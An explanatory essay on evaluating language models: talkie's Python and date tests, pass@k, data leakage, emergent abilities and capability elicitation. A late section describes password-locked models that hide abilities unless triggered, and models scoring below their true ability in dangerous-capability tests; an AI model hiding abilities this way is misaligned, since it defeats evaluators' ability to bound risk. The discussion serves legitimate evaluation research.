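Levine and colleagues tested pairs of vintage and modern models of increasing size on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem gives the name of a Python function, its inputs and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and software runs tests on the result.

A model that has never seen Python cannot know its syntax, so the researchers put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as worked examples. According to *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, a copy of the model on the sharing site Hugging Face, talkie can take in only 2,048 tokens (a few pages of text) at a time, which left little room for examples.

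Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and the score was the share of problems it solved at least once. The vintage models scored far below the modern, web-trained ones but improved slowly and steadily with size. The published chart's scale stops at 25%, so even the best web-trained model solved well under a third of the problems.

All the vintage models' correct answers were either simple one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to a program already in the prompt. The example that Levine and colleagues chose to publish is a problem called `decode_shift`. The prompt includes a function that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and asks for the function that decodes it. The central part of the encoding function and talkie's answer are:

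```
encode:  chr(((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))
decode:  chr(((ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))
```

Here `ord` turns a character into a number and `chr` does the reverse. Subtracting `ord("a")` numbers the letters from 0 to 25, and `% 26` takes the remainder after division by 26, so that letters near the end of the alphabet wrap around to the start. The letter x is number 23. Adding 5 gives 28, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the encoded letter is c. Talkie's version starts from 2, subtracts 5 to get −3, and takes the remainder, which in Python is 23, the number for x.

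Talkie had changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues write that this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but a much simpler process could also produce the same change. The line has three plus or minus signs in its arithmetic, and reversing the first one gives the correct answer. A program that copied the line and reversed one of the three signs at random would be right a third of the time and almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

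The answer was also a little lucky. In some other languages, including C, the remainder of −3 is −3, so the same edit would fail for letters near the start of the alphabet. Talkie had no information about which rule Python follows unless one of the examples happened to show it.

The researchers could test whether talkie understood the task by counting how often it reversed the first sign and how often it made some other change. They could also ask for a function that shifts the letters five places *further*, where copying the minus sign would be wrong. A program that copies functions from the prompt and changes one symbol at a time would be a useful baseline for HumanEval as a whole. Van Adrichem and colleagues built this kind of baseline for verb tense by counting words in OLMo2's training data. Levine and colleagues report nothing similar, so it isn't clear how many of the vintage models'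 successes go beyond copying and editing.

Even a one-line program needs correct brackets and syntax to run, and the model had apparently learned these from a few functions in its prompt. Performance improved steadily with model size, which suggests that larger vintage models might do better. But Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a long way from learning to program.

### What 100 attempts measure

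The measure in this test is called pass@100. In general, pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts on average has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

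| Chance per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

Researchers do not know *p*, so they estimate pass@*k* from a sample. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them are correct, the usual estimate is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random include no correct one. For example, if one attempt out of 200 is correct, pass@100 is 0.5, because a random half of the attempts has an even chance of including it. With exactly 100 attempts, one correct answer gives full credit for the problem. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

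An average success rate is not enough to calculate pass@100, because problems differ in difficulty. *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025) reports both figures for a version of Qwen3-4B on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real bugs in Python software. The model solved 4.0% of the tasks with one attempt and 25.1% with 100. If the model had a 4% chance of solving each task on every attempt, pass@100 would be about 98%. It evidently had a fair chance on about a quarter of the tasks and almost none on the others.

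Pass@100 is a sensible way to look for the first traces of an ability, since a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts would score almost zero on pass@1. But it is a poor measure of usefulness, because somebody still has to find the correct program among 100, which is easy only with a ready-made set of tests. It also favours models that make varied guesses, since they have more chances to hit the right one. The comparison with the twin is fair because both models had 100 attempts, but a score of a few per cent for the vintage model could come from a very low success rate on each attempt.

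### Surprise at events after 1930

Vintage models also provide evidence about dates. Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how surprising it found them. The measure is bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes.

Surprise rose after 1930, with a particularly clear increase in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

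Luo and colleagues repeated this kind of test on events from Wikipedia's timelines and included the year in the text. Talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones. For a description of 100 letters, this difference makes the later text about a hundred trillion times less probable. For comparison, they tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which has a cutoff in 2023. Its average stayed roughly flat across the decades, so descriptions of later events are not inherently harder to predict. The average rose after Llama's own cutoff, though only 38 events fell in that period.

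This shows that the training text mostly stops where it should, but it doesn't show that talkie can infer the current date. A description of a moon landing or a United Nations vote contains names and phrases that barely existed in 1930, and any model that wasn't trained on them would assign them a low probability. The largest increase comes late for a similar reason. Many of the people and institutions in the news in 1935 were already well known in 1930, and some later text about the 1930s and 1940s had also leaked into the training data.

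Talkie does not seem able to work out its own cutoff. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* quotes Duvenaud as saying that the model has no system prompt and, as far as the team can tell, isn't yet smart enough to work out its cutoff by introspection. This fits the results for OLMo2, which learned to state its year from fine-tuning examples that mostly mentioned the same recent year. By contrast, the first stage of talkie's fine-tuning used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar works from many different years, including an 1859 guide to manners and a 1914 book of practical formulas.

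Training on old text doesn't automatically teach a model how decades differ, either. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found talkie only modestly good at writing in the style of a given decade. When asked for a 19th-century style, talkie tended to sound too modern, probably because more of its training text comes from later decades.

### How later text gets into an old corpus

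Levine and colleagues report leaks of later information into their vintage model, although they call such models "contamination-free by construction". When they asked who was president of the United States in 1936, the model named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed laws from his New Deal, two of them with the wrong year. The report's text attributes this leak to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version, but the example's caption attributes it to the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

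The researchers had trained a classifier to find and remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. A wrong date in a library catalogue can let a whole modern book into the training data. An old book can also contain newer text, and The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...* gives the example of a book from 1925 with a preface added in 1960. Modern AI systems transcribe scans better, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts.

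Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to their probable sources. The model has a cutoff of 1913 but had learned about the 1918 founding of Czechoslovakia, and an earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Both facts appeared in long-running series that the catalogue dated by their first volume, so a filter based on those dates would let in every later volume. One series was a government publication on minerals that started in 1882, and the other was the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which started in 1789.

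They also measured leakage more systematically by describing events to each model without giving the year and asking what it knew about them. Under their looser criterion, an answer counted if it contained correct information beyond the description. The table shows the percentage of such answers for the chat versions of the larger models.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
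|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3 | 0.9 |

Talkie showed knowledge of about nine of the 1,025 later events, but none of these answers met the stricter criterion, which also required the correct year. The first two models showed almost no knowledge of later events, but they also knew almost nothing about the events they should have known, so this result is weak evidence about their training data. The same caution applies to talkie's base version, which showed knowledge of 0.3% of later events but only 8.8% of earlier ones.

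Asking only one question per event can also miss a leak. In a previous run, talkie's chat version correctly dated the New Deal to 1933, although in the published results it gave no correct year for any event after 1930. A model's answers can also contradict a leaked fact that it contains. The Decoder reports that when someone asked talkie whether a second world war was coming, it answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Striking or naive predictions are therefore poor evidence of what the training data contained.

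Post-training can also introduce modern influences. After the stage with old manuals, Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's replies, and trained talkie to produce replies that the judge preferred. They then fine-tuned it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in numbered lists, like modern web articles. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, is interested in models trained entirely on licensed or out-of-copyright data. He thinks the base model qualifies but the chat model doesn't fully, because its fine-tuning used modern models.

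Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by limiting the fine-tuning responses to words from an old source passage and a short list of function words. One version of TypewriterLM had still learned that the International Labour Organization was founded in 1919. Restricting the fine-tuning data can't remove a leak already in the pre-training text.

How much these leaks matter depends on the test. The leaks researchers have found concern politics and war, which would not help a model write Python. But talkie's training data includes scientific journals, and if a journal was dated by its first volume, articles from the 1960s containing computer programs could have been included. A large amount of leaked code would probably have produced better results than one-line answers, so the Python test is still fairly good evidence of generalisation. It would be stronger evidence if the researchers searched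 the training data for programs and published the result.

Leaks would do far more damage to a test of discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest similar tests with later inventions, such as the helicopter and the photocopier. In any of these tests, a single misdated physics book or patent could contain the whole answer, so a leakage rate of 0.9% would be too high.

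### Fine-tuning talkie to repair software

The Python test asks what a vintage model can learn from a prompt. Someone can also train such a model on programming and measure how far it gets. ricdomolm, in *talkie-1930-coder*, describes a version of talkie's base model fine-tuned on 100,000 recorded runs in which agents repaired software. (The developer is the same Olmedo who made mini-coder.)

The resulting model attempted 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by typing commands in a terminal. In five runs it solved 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16 tasks, an average of 4.48%. The developer gave the web-trained twin the same treatment. ricdomolm reports in *talkie-web-coder* that it solved 31, 23 and 23 tasks in three runs, an average of 5.75%.

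The twin's lead is about six tasks out of 446. The two model descriptions give the scores as 4.48 ± 0.69 and 5.75 ± 1.04, but these margins are the standard deviations of single runs. To compare the averages:

1. The standard error of each average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. This gives 0.69 ÷ √5 = 0.31 for the vintage model and 1.04 ÷ √3 = 0.60 for the twin.
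2. The standard error of the difference is √(0.31² + 0.60²) = 0.67 percentage points.
3. The difference is 1.27 points, or 1.9 standard errors. With so few runs, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.15.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 3.4 points, so the two models could be equally good, or the twin could be nearly twice as good. The interval understates the uncertainty, because each model was fine-tuned only once and a repeat run could have given somewhat different results.

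The results suggest, but do not establish, that pre-training on modern text hardly matters. The vintage model reached 78% of its twin's score, and it solved real problems in a kind of software that did not exist when its pre-training text was written. Memorised solutions can't explain this, as long as the fine-tuning runs did not include the test tasks. The twin's pre-training text could have included web discussions of the same bugs, so its lead may not reflect better programming.

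But both models failed more than 94% of the tasks, so the test may have been too hard to reveal a difference in ability that might appear on easier problems. FineWeb consists of general web pages and includes some code, but developers now train their models on far more code, along with recordings of agents at work. The comparison therefore shows how much ordinary web text adds to old books for this task, but not how much pre-training contributes overall.

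Results from Olmedo's earlier models suggest that pre-training contributes a lot when it includes plenty of code. He fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on 400,000 recorded runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 18.6% of tasks and the 4-billion-parameter model solved 26.8%. The smaller model is about an eighth of talkie's size and scored four times as high. The comparison is loose because Olmedo's models were trained on four times as many runs, from a different source, and tested on a slightly different set of tasks. Still, Qwen3-4B scored 4.0% without this fine-tuning, close to what talkie reached after 100,000 examples.

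Talkie-1930-coder shows that a model can learn some software repair after pre-training on text that contains practically no code. It does not show that a model can use a computer without training, since it was fine-tuned on 100,000 runs. How much the old text helped is unknown, because there is no score for a model given only the fine-tuning, starting from random weights. If that model solved almost nothing, then general skill with language, learned from books and newspapers, would account for most of talkie's success.

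## New ability or hidden ability: emergence and elicitation

When a model passes a test that earlier or smaller models failed, it may have gained a new ability, or those models may have had the ability too and failed because the test was scored too harshly or its questions were asked in the wrong way. Researchers call it emergence when an ability that nobody directly trained for appears in larger or longer-trained models. Elicitation means using a better prompt, a tool or a little training to bring out an ability that a model already has.

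### The case for sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". As model size increases, test scores stay close to chance and then rise sharply, so extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted the rise. One of their examples is a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

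In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without the redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

Wei and colleagues note that pre-training does not explicitly include these tasks, so the abilities are untrained in the sense that nobody targeted them. They also warn that the model size at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data can lower it. Fine-tuning on instructions, for example, made LaMDA models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at 68 billion. Another team soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design. In Toolformer, tools likewise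 generally helped only the larger models.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and a correct answer needs *L* tokens in a row, the chance of a fully correct answer is roughly

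*p*^*L*.

Suppose a tool call is 20 tokens long and the software accepts it only if every token is right.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole call correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

When accuracy per token rises by a tenth, from 0.90 to 0.99, whole-call success rises almost sevenfold. If four models of increasing size had these accuracies, a chart of whole-call success would suggest a sudden new ability, while per-token accuracy would rise gradually.

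Small test sets make the jump look sharper. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 would get about one call in 87 right, so it would score zero on a test of 100 calls almost a third of the time. A reader could easily conclude from that score that the model can't call tools at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the scores improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities they examined on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, relied on exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, which give no credit for a near miss. They then produced "emergent" abilities in small image models by counting an output as a success only if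 its error fell below a chosen cutoff.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, the probability that small models assigned to the correct answer was already rising while the models still scored close to chance. They objected that this rise does not explain why the scores then jump, or at what model size.

### What the scoring argument leaves standing

Strict scoring is right for someone who needs a working tool call. A booking made for Thursday instead of Wednesday may be wrong by only one token, but it still leaves the pears without a booking on Wednesday. The rise from 12% to 82% is therefore a real change in what a user can do with the model. Schaeffer and colleagues show that someone might have predicted it by measuring single tokens.

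Partial credit can also be misleading. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute, gives the example of a model that adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

The formula *p*^*L* is only a rough guide, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes that all tokens are equally hard and that mistakes are independent. In a real call, the model copies most of the tokens from the tool's definition and works out only a few. A model that averages 0.95 per token on 20-token calls could fail every call by always getting the same token wrong, or it could write 95% of its calls perfectly and get every token wrong in the rest. To forecast success, an evaluator needs to know which tokens the model gets wrong as well as how many.

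Multiplying token probabilities also can't explain jumps on tests where the answer is a single letter. Multiple-choice scoring can still hide gradual progress, because a model gets no credit until it gives the right option the highest probability. The Brier score avoids this by using the probability the model gives each option, and LaMDA's jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to it. But Berti and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Du and colleagues in which jumps remained after the same change. The study followed three models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on two multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects.

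The evidence from Schaeffer and colleagues supports the conclusion that a sharp curve under strict scoring is not enough to establish that a language model has an emergent ability. They explicitly do not claim that language models cannot have such abilities.

### Abilities that depend on examples in the prompt

Another explanation is that many apparently separate abilities are uses of a single one, in-context learning. Lu and colleagues (2023, summarised by Berti and colleagues) tested models from four families on 22 tasks, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks, one testing remembered facts about Hinduism and the other testing the grammar of nonsense words.

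Lu and colleagues concluded that these abilities depend on in-context learning, and that instruction tuning (fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions) improves performance without creating genuine reasoning. On this view, instruction tuning has taught a modern assistant to get from an instruction what it would otherwise get from examples, so it can use in-context learning to do a new task without them.

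If that is right, fewer abilities count as emergent, but in-context learning still needs an explanation. This explanation would also fit the GPT4Tools results, in which the instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 could use tools from their descriptions alone but the base model OPT-13B could not.

Berti and colleagues doubt that Lu and colleagues' conclusion still holds, because later models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 score highly on hard maths and science questions. But developers trained these later models far more heavily on reasoning than the models Lu and colleagues tested, so the high scores may come from abilities taught in post-training rather than abilities that emerge without it.

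### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines another way a model can seem to have gained an ability. Developers increasingly include pre-training material that resembles the tests, such as questions with lettered answers. This differs from contamination with the test questions themselves, because a model can learn how to take multiple-choice tests without having seen any question from the one it will face.

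"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. With the same amount of pre-training compute, models from after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice data, which contained about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests and 600,000 maths examples. Both differences fell to half a point, and neither was statistically significant.

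The newer models' advantage depended heavily on the format of the questions. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, without listing the options. Old and new models did equally well under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with lettered options, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorised answers would have helped in both versions, so the newer models had probably become better at handling lettered options.

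To find where emergence begins, they fitted the scores to

score = guessing level + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*),

where *C* is the computation used in pre-training, *c* is the point at which scores start to rise and α is the slope after that. For the older models on MMLU, the rise began at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the scale of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. After each model had practised on 64,000 examples, it began at 5.6 × 10²⁰, the scale of a model with 410 million. The threshold had moved by a factor of 23 with no change in the scoring method. Switching to the Brier score, in contrast, did not remove the jump.

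For MMLU, this suggests that the small models had learned some of the answers but couldn't express them as letters. Old and new models also scored nearly the same without lettered options, which supports this. The GSM8K result is more ambiguous, because solving maths problems is a skill and 600,000 examples may well have taught some of it.

### Jumps that depend on luck in training

Researchers usually train one model of each size because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. (This is not the Zhao group behind *Set the Clock*.) They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that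 had learned a method that worked for longer numbers and one that had not.

An invented example shows how this can produce a jump. Suppose successful models score 90 and failures score 0.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Typical (median) score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 18 | 0 |
| Second | 40% | 36 | 0 |
| Third | 60% | 54 | 90 |
| Largest | 80% | 72 | 90 |

The chance of success rises steadily with model size, but a researcher who trains one model per size will probably see the score jump from 0 to 90 at a size that depends partly on luck.

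Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 random ways, then continued its training on news mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some of the 80 models stayed near 0% on MMLU because they did not produce valid answers, while the others reached at least 25%, the score for guessing. A model three times as large reached at least 25% every time. The two groups still appeared when the researchers measured probabilities instead of right answers, so strict scoring had not created them. But resetting two layers is only a rough substitute for repeating all of pre-training.

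In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model when its performance jumps. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some small models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In a given model, the probability of the right answer jumped between two consecutive saved versions.

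The researchers then took the earlier of those two versions and replaced the attention patterns of 16 attention heads with those from the later version. An attention pattern determines which earlier tokens a head draws information from. The replacement gave the earlier version most of the ability without changing its weights, so the other components it needed were evidently already there. The tasks were very simple, and the two versions were usually only 1,000 training steps apart out of 143,000, so this does not show that complex abilities are hidden in much earlier models.

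Charts that combine many models look smoother. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two sets of models from a public leaderboard, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 tests. Individual models could still show sudden jumps, because jumps at different model sizes would average out to a gradual slope. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, still describes it as contested whether emergence is sudden.

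### Forecasting tool use before it appears

If tool use appears suddenly, a developer can't judge halfway through pre-training which of several models will be good at it. *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes a four-step method for forecasting this ability from ordinary tests on which models improve gradually.

1. Collect candidate tests (they used 42) and measure how closely the scores on each follow tool-use scores across existing models.
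2. Train small models on different data, and others on the same kind of data in a different random order. A test is more useful if its scores vary a lot with the data and little with the random order.
3. Give each test a weight that combines these two properties.
4. Add up a new model's weighted scores on the tests partway through pre-training, and rank it against other models by the total.

Scores on reasoning and problem-solving tests followed tool use most closely. Some of the closest matches, including programming and maths tests, were too unstable early in training, so the researchers examined six steadier tests. Two Chinese-language reading tests were the least affected by noise.

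They then forecast how six versions of a model would rank. The versions combined three ways of filtering the data with two learning-rate schedules, which control how much each training step changes the weights. Six versions make 15 pairs, and random guessing would put 7.5 of them in the wrong order on average. The table shows how many pairs were forecast in the wrong order for two model sizes on two tests of tool use.

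| Tokens of pre-training | 1.8B, T-Eval | 1.8B, CIBench | 7B, T-Eval | 7B, CIBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.4 trillion | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.2 trillion | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.6 trillion | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The strong result in the last row is hardly an early forecast, because pre-training ended at 3.6 trillion tokens. The method did better than the first two rows suggest, because the researchers counted ties as errors. Three of the 15 pairs were ties, since the two schedules had not yet produced different models at that stage. Among the other 12 pairs, the method made two errors for the smaller model and none for the larger one. It could therefore identify the better data early, as long as the comparison was between three fixed ways of filtering it.

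A method can rank models correctly without predicting how well each will perform. At the end of pre-training, the weighted scores used for the forecast were about 47 for the small models and 52 for the large ones. Their T-Eval scores were about 23 and 58. Nothing in the method would have predicted that a five-point difference in weighted scores would correspond to a 35-point difference in tool use. The six small models' T-Eval scores also all lie within two points of each other, so a different random seed might have changed their order.

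The abstract claims "bounded extrapolation guarantees", but the paper derives no numerical limit on the error. Its argument assumes that each early score is a linear function of final tool-use ability, plus noise. If this is true, a weighted sum of these scores should rank models well, but a sceptic would question whether an ability that appears suddenly has such a simple relation to earlier scores.

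Tool use also did not emerge from pre-training alone. It remained negligible until the researchers fine-tuned the models on a dataset of function calls, five times over. The method predicts how well a model will learn to use tools when taught, which can still help a developer choose training data.

### Telling a revealed ability from a taught one

Fine-tuning can raise a score in two ways, by bringing out something the model could already do or by teaching it something new. The number of examples it needs is a useful clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this into a measurement. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss on the correct answer, which is −log₂ of the probability it gives to that answer, in bits. The excess description length, or EDL, is then

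EDL = sum over all examples of (loss before training on the example − final loss on new examples).

Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and each model's loss falls from 4 bits to 0.5. The first model's loss drops to 0.5 after one example, so its EDL is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 bits. The second model improves steadily over all 100 examples, with an average loss of 2.25 bits, so its EDL is 100 × (2.25 − 0.5) = 175 bits. A test before and after training would show no difference between them, but the second model had to absorb 50 times as much information.

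A single example can be enough when the model only has to find out which of its abilities to use. A model could reasonably answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which kind of answer the user wants. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to real language models, reports that a few bits from one example can often unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly finds that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap.

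But quick learning doesn't prove that an ability was hidden. One example could teach a model that the warehouse tool measures temperature in tenths of a degree, even if the model had never seen that convention. Donoway and colleagues also warn that a model often learns an answer's format from the first few examples but its content more slowly, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself.

Researchers can also remove the target content from the training examples, as van Adrichem and colleagues did with four-digit years. For tool use, a comparable test would keep the format of the calls but choose the tools and arguments at random. If training on these examples still raised the score on real requests, the format had probably been the obstacle.

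A third approach is to give the same fine-tuning to a model that lacks the relevant pre-training, as with the talkie coders. If that model learns almost nothing from the examples, the examples alone can't explain the original model's success. The two models should be equally capable in other respects, or the comparison will mostly measure general ability.

If training a model on one skill also improves an unrelated skill, the model probably had the second skill already. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to fully recover a hidden ability without the password. It also unlocked other abilities, including some locked with different passwords. The demonstrations could hardly have taught those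 other abilities, so the training must have removed whatever was suppressing them. However, an ability that researchers hide on purpose may be easier to recover than one that a model has never displayed.

A lack of transfer suggests that training taught the model something new and narrow rather than drawing out a hidden ability. The AgentLM shopping agents, which failed when their actions were renamed, had mostly learned a particular interface. Giving a model many attempts before and after training, as Zhai did, can also show whether training added abilities or only made existing ones more reliable.

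### What a failed test shows

Elicitation can raise scores substantially. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned older base models once on the practice data, their scores rose by an average of about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Changes outside the weights can matter as much, as error messages did for function calls and documentation did for the renamed Google commands. These cases show how far a first attempt at a test can fall short, though they are not typical, because researchers tend to publish the methods that worked.

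A test score is a lower bound on ability. A model that solves 30% of the tasks can solve at least that many, apart from lucky guesses, and might solve more with better help. If it solves none, the bound is zero, and an evaluator learns very little from this unless the attempt to elicit the ability was thorough. Repeating the same test does not fix this, because if a model fails 100 independent attempts, its success rate is probably below 3%, but that estimate applies only to that prompt, those tools and those weights.

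A company that underestimates a model's abilities when choosing one misses an opportunity. An underestimate is more serious when an evaluator is judging whether a model could help with a cyberattack, because the evaluator needs an upper bound on what the model can do. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have repeatedly found hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release. In their tests with password-protected abilities, fine-tuning was the most effective way to bring the abilities out. Putting worked examples in the prompt and writing the beginning of the model's answer were both moderately effective.

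Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two common approaches to eliciting a model's abilities. An evaluator can prompt a "helpful-only" model, which does not refuse requests, and give it suitable tools. The same model can then be used for many tests. The evaluator can instead fine-tune a model for each dangerous task, which takes more work but usually gives a tighter bound. Greenblatt and Roger caution that fine-tuning may be unreliable without high-quality demonstrations, for instance when the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing them. In those cases, the model may score low even though it is better at the task than its examiners.

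Partial credit can give some warning of a jump in performance. In the 20-token example, a model that gets 1% of calls right needs only 15 percentage points more accuracy per token to get 36% right. An evaluator who records only the 1% would miss this. Checking which steps of a task the model already completes would show how much a small improvement could raise its success rate.

### When elicitation becomes teaching

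The more an evaluator trains a model, the weaker the result is as evidence of what the model could do before. Talkie-1930-coder could fix a few real bugs after fine-tuning, but nobody would conclude that the original model had a hidden ability to repair Python. Heavy fine-tuning can similarly make a harmless model look dangerous, and a developer could fairly object that the evaluator's training had created the danger.

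How much this matters depends on who might use the ability. If anyone can download the weights, an attacker can fine-tune the model too, so a skill that takes 1,000 examples to teach is part of the risk. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources could bring out a hidden ability, while teaching a new one requires more data and computation. If the concern is what an assistant will do by itself in ordinary use, a skill it learned only during the evaluation should not count.

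Evaluators can help readers distinguish a new ability from a hidden one by reporting the score after 0, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 training examples, along with the resources each step required, and by training a weaker control model on the same examples. If the model under test jumps from 2% to 60% after 10 examples while the control stays at 2%, the ability was almost certainly already present and easy to elicit. If both models climb slowly and reach 60% only after 10,000 examples, the evaluation has mainly measured how well models learn from the examples.
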